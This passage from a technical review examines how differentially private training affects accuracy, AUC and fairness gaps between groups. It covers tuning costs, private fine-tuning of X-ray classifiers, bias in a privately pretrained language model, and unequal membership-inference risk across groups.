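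The significance tests compare five training runs per model. All five runs use the same test set, so the tests don't account for chance in which examples it contains. They also aren't corrected for the dozens of comparisons made. These problems could matter for the added gap of 0.7 points on Adult, but hardly for the added gap of 25 points on MNIST.

Tuning was worthwhile even where it didn't close the gap. Across the range of settings on Adult, Compas and CelebA, private models with higher accuracy tended to have smaller gaps, and the most accurate ones had similar gaps. When Demelius and colleagues ranked settings by how well they worked without privacy, the private model's gap varied unpredictably. They expect little extra benefit from choosing settings based on the gap as well as accuracy.

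### How the choice of measure changes the result

Private training can lower a group's accuracy without changing its AUC, because accuracy depends on the decision threshold and AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a lender approves scores above 0.5, and a group has two borrowers who would repay, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and two who would default, with scores of 0.4 and 0.3. If private training lowers all four scores by 0.15, the group's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, but its AUC stays at 100%.

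The next table compares three measures on the same experiments. Each entry shows the gap in the non-private model, then in the private one. The AUC column uses models tuned for AUC, and the other two use models tuned for accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap | AUC gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 11.3 → 11.8 | 4.8 → 4.7 | 6.6 → 6.5 |
| LSAC | 2.0 → 0.9 | 3.5 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 0.5 |
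| Compas | 4.9 → 2.7 | 0.8 → 0.7 | 24.4 → 28.5 |
| ACS Employment | 0.8 → 0.7 | 3.5 → 4.3 | 41.8 → 47.6 |
| CelebA | 5.4 → 9.3 | 3.3 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 25.4 |
| MNIST | 8.8 → 36.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | Not applicable |

Compas is the only dataset where tuning removed the accuracy gap that privacy added, but its equalized odds gap is 4 points larger with privacy than without. On the employment data, privacy did not change the accuracy gap but widened the other two gaps, and tuning did not significantly improve any of the fairness measures. CelebA is the only dataset with the same result in every column.

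In the MNIST row, privacy adds 27 points to the accuracy gap between 2s and 8s, but only about 1 point to the AUC gap. This suggests that the private network still gives 8s a higher score for "8" than it gives other digits, but seldom one high enough to make "8" its top answer. Only about 1% of the training digits were 8s, compared with about 10% of the test digits. Raising every image's score for "8" by a fixed amount might therefore correct many of the misclassified 8s, and it would not weaken the privacy guarantee if the amount came from public information.

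### DPSGD-Global-Adapt against a stronger baseline

In Esipova and colleagues' tests on MNIST, DPSGD-Global-Adapt added 36 points less to the accuracy gap than a rather weak DP-SGD baseline did. When Demelius and colleagues gave both methods their best clipping threshold but otherwise reused non-private settings, the accuracy gap was 33.4 points with DP-SGD and 32.2 with DPSGD-Global-Adapt. After they tuned both methods fully, the gaps were 36.3 and 25.6. The advantage of DPSGD-Global-Adapt was therefore about 1 point in the first comparison and 11 in the second, down from 36 in Esipova and colleagues' tests.

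With full tuning, the method also narrowed the CelebA gap from 9.3 points to 8.0. It made no significant difference to the accuracy gap on LSAC, Compas or the employment data. It rarely did harm, so it remains a reasonable alternative to DP-SGD, but it is unlikely to fix a large gap.

### What tuning costs in privacy

If a hyperparameter search selects a setting only when Anna's record is in the data, publishing that setting reveals that her record was included. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) shows that this leak can occur even if the final model is private but the search was not.

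Simply adding up the privacy losses can give a high total ε even when every trial is private. In five-fold cross-validation, each record helps train four of the five models for each setting. At ε = 5 per model, a search through 384 settings therefore has a total ε of up to 384 × 4 × 5 = 7,680.

Liu and Talwar found a much cheaper way in 2019. Each trial picks a setting at random, trains a private model and scores it on public data. After every trial the search stops with probability γ, and it then releases only the best model. Let P be the probability that one trial produces a particular model, and B the probability that it produces a better one. The search releases that model with probability

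γP / [(γ + (1 − γ)B) · (γ + (1 − γ)(B + P))].

Under pure DP, changing one person's record changes P and B by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and each of the two factors in the denominator therefore change by at most e^ε, so the whole search satisfies DP with 3ε. This bound does not depend on γ, so it is the same whether the expected number of trials is ten or a thousand. Papernot and Steinke improved this result and extended it to the kind of accounting that suits DP-SGD. Zhao and colleagues used their method, with a different rule for the random number of trials, to account for the privacy loss from tuning their clipping thresholds.

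Even tripling ε weakens the guarantee a lot when ε is 5. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues put their total ε at 27: 20 for cross-validation, 2 for the search and 5 for the final model. At ε = 27, the guarantee allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of 500 billion. The 2 for the search also assumes that the search was randomized, but elsewhere they call it exhaustive. Demelius and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from tuning, so their ε = 5 covers a single training run.

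Tuning may leak much less in practice than the bounds allow. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which the known bound is almost exact. But according to Demelius and colleagues' summary, its attacks on real tuning found much less leakage, and hardly any when the attacker could not influence the validation step. A lender with access to a similar public dataset can avoid leakage from tuning by using that dataset instead of its private data.

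### Private fine-tuning of image classifiers

Pretraining a network on public data and then fine-tuning it with DP-SGD greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reached 83.8% accuracy this way at ε = 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) also looked at gaps between groups. They pretrained a network with 72 million parameters on 14 million ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned it to detect medical conditions in chest X-rays.

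| Dataset | X-rays | AUC, non-private | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 81.1% | 79.5% | 76.4% |

They grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by combinations of age, sex and race and measured how far each group's AUC fell below the overall AUC. Over 20 runs per model, the private models' gaps at ε = 8 were about the same as the non-private models' gaps. The difference between the two centred on zero for groups of every size but varied more among small groups. They report similar results on CheXpert and at smaller values of ε, and conclude that private models do not inherently have the large added gaps found in earlier work.

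This is the best evidence that private training on a realistic task need not widen gaps between groups. Its main weakness is the choice of AUC, which would have hidden nearly all of the added gap on MNIST. A hospital that flags patients above a fixed score needs each group's error rates at that score, which AUC does not measure. The privacy guarantee also covers only the X-rays used for fine-tuning, not the photographs used in pretraining.

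Berrada and colleagues made several changes that help DP-SGD generally. They used very large batches, averaged the parameters over training, tuned the noise level and chose a network without batch normalization, a common component that mixes information between examples. They also found no larger gaps in private models trained from scratch on smaller datasets, so good training may matter as much as pretraining.

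### What pretraining changes in the bounds

Pretraining gives a learner a guess about a rare subpopulation before it sees any private records. Suppose there are two possible labels and the guess is wrong with probability π, which is at most 50%. If the subpopulation has ℓ records, the inequalities behind Lemma 1 imply that a purely private learner's error is at least the smaller of

π and 1/(1 + e^(ℓε)).

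This extension of the lemma is original to this reference. The learner can keep the guess or follow the records, whichever is wrong less often.

| Records of the subpopulation | ε = 1, no useful guess | ε = 1, guess wrong 5% of the time | ε = 0.1, no useful guess | ε = 0.1, guess wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 5.0% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 37.8% | 5.0% |
| 20 | about 0 | about 0 | 11.9% | 5.0% |
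| 50 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A good guess removes most of the unavoidable harm to subpopulations with only a few records, but it doesn't make those records more useful. At ε = 0.1, a private learner still needs 30 records from a subpopulation before it can improve on a guess that is wrong 5% of the time, while a non-private learner needs one.

The benefit therefore depends on how well the public data represent each group. Suppose the guess is wrong 5% of the time for most subpopulations but 30% of the time for those in one minority. Ordinary fine-tuning could correct these errors with one record from each subpopulation. With the same records, a learner satisfying pure differential privacy at ε = 1 would still err at least 26.9% of the time on the minority's subpopulations, so a gap that began in the public data would remain.

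Pretraining plausibly helps with the upper bound too. Good pretrained features place people with the same label close together, so in a strongly regularized linear model more records support each person's decision, and noise is less likely to change it. Training only the last layer also means adding noise to far fewer parameters. But the AUC results for chest X-rays don't test this explanation. A test would need to compare each group's margins to the noise on its scores, both with and without pretrained features.

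### Newer tests on image generators and language models

In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) pretrained a face-image generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces and fine-tuned it on two sets of real photographs, CelebA and FairFace. They applied private updates only to the layers that link labels to images. They then trained classifiers on the generated faces and tested them on real ones. For each attribute, such as smiling or being in one's twenties, they calculated the share of the classifier's AUC lost to privacy.

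| Dataset | ε | Average AUC, non-private → private | Correlation between how common an attribute is and its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 10 | 87.2% → 59.5% | −0.73 |
| FairFace | 1 | 87.2% → 51.4% | 0.02 |
| CelebA | 10 | 89.1% → 78.9% | −0.08 |
| CelebA | 1 | 89.1% → 54.8% | −0.11 |

Only the first correlation is statistically significant. Rare groups in FairFace lost more at ε = 10, while on CelebA rarity hardly mattered. At ε = 1, the classifiers had an AUC of 51%, which is close to guessing for everyone, so rare groups had little room to lose more than common ones. This looks like the same levelling down that very strict privacy caused in the long-tailed data. It may also explain the weak correlations at ε = 1, which Archbold and colleagues treat as further evidence that group size does not explain the harm.

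They also point to common groups with large losses, such as people in their twenties and Latino people in FairFace, who both lost more than 20%, though this is unremarkable given the average loss of 32%. Smiling is a better example because it is common in CelebA and still had a large loss. They suggest that noise more easily erases attributes visible in only a small part of the face, which would fit theories in which both a group's size and the strength of its features matter. The error bars cover repeated training of the classifiers but not of the generators, so chance variation in training the generators could account for some of the differences.

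*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares two non-private Gemma models with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that Google pretrained from scratch with DP-SGD at ε = 2. One kind of test uses pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype, and measures how often the model assigns that sentence the higher probability. A neutral model would score 50%.

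| Test | VaultGemma 1B (private) | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, nine kinds of bias | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| WinoBias, needs knowledge of occupations | 50.3% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | 61.6% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The private model was closer to neutral on the first two tests. When the models wrote text freely, the results depended on the measure. The private model had the smallest difference in how respectfully it described men and women (0.8 points, against 5.4 and 4.0 for the other two models), but the largest difference in positive and negative tone (2.2 points, against 0.4 for both of the others). On multiple-choice questions and on predicting incomes from examples in the prompt, all three models did too poorly for group comparisons to be very informative.

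Tenorio and colleagues suggest that DP weakens memorized associations between groups and stereotypes. Alternatively, the private model may have learned less about the world. A model that had never learned who usually does which job would also score 50% on the second test. The three models also differ in generation, size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of privacy.

Private fine-tuning may have different effects from private pretraining. Tenorio and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Srivastava and colleagues that private fine-tuning can amplify stereotypes because it reduces the influence of examples that contradict them. This is similar to the argument about rare guesses above, because the stereotype comes from the public model and there are too few private records to correct it.

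### Measured privacy risk in different groups

The same ε applies to everyone in a dataset, but it only limits how well an attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the training data. Researchers often express the attacker's success as an advantage, which is twice the accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0. If the record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, pure DP limits the advantage to 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 99 at ε = 5. The guarantee at ε = 1 could therefore hold even if attackers had an advantage of 2 points against one group and 40 against another.

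Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured how much the risk differs in practice by testing how well an attacker can tell models trained with a particular record from models trained without it. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold set for that record. The researchers trained 400 models and decided by coin toss which records went into each, so they could use the same models to test all 600 records. The most direct method, training 400 separate models for each record, would have taken 240,000 training runs.

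The next table shows the difference in average advantage between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points. The groups are the MNIST digits.

| How the attacker sets the threshold | Ordinary training | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| One for all records | 2.45 | 2.63 |
| One for each group | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One for each record | 4.92 | 3.54 |

With the weaker attacks, DP-SGD seemed to leave the difference in risk unchanged or increase it slightly. With the stronger attack, the measured difference was larger in both models, and DP-SGD reduced it by about a quarter. An audit that uses only a weak attack can therefore miss unequal protection.

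The sharper attack probably overstates the level of risk, however. It appears to set each record's threshold using the same runs that are used to measure its success. With 400 runs, that alone would give the attack an apparent advantage of about 6 points against a model that leaks nothing. The inflation affects every group, so it distorts the differences between groups less than the level of risk in each.

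Yang and colleagues found that groups with longer gradients were more exposed, because longer gradients change the model more. Clipping also tends to harm these groups most. A lower clipping threshold for such a group would protect its members better, but would further reduce their influence on the model and probably the model's accuracy for them. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that leaving a vulnerable group out of the training data only shifts the vulnerability to another group.

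### Subgroups too small to measure

If private training turns 7.5% of the decisions about a subgroup from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, the subgroup's accuracy falls by 5 points. A researcher needs about 300 members of the subgroup in the test set to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level. If the subgroup makes up one person in a thousand, the test set has to contain about 300,000 people, nearly as many as there are X-rays in MIMIC-CXR.

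The subpopulations in the lower bounds are far smaller than this. A subpopulation with five training records has on average one member in a test set a fifth the size of the training set, and 37% of the time it has none. Researchers can pool many such subpopulations, as Sanyal and colleagues did, but an average change of zero may mean that half of them lost 10 points and the other half gained 10. The same applies to the small patient groups in the chest X-ray study, where the private and non-private gaps differed more from group to group. Repeating the training 20 times averages out the randomness in training but adds no patients to the test set. Berrada and colleagues say that similar gaps may require a minimum subgroup size, which depends on the data and on how much the subgroups resemble one another.

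A benchmark can also test only the groups that someone has recorded. CelebA has labels for eyeglasses and neckties but not for most of the ways faces differ, and Adult describes Americans in 1994. With enough test data, a lender can check the groups it has recorded. For unrecorded groups, it can at least send applicants who resemble very few training records to a human reviewer.
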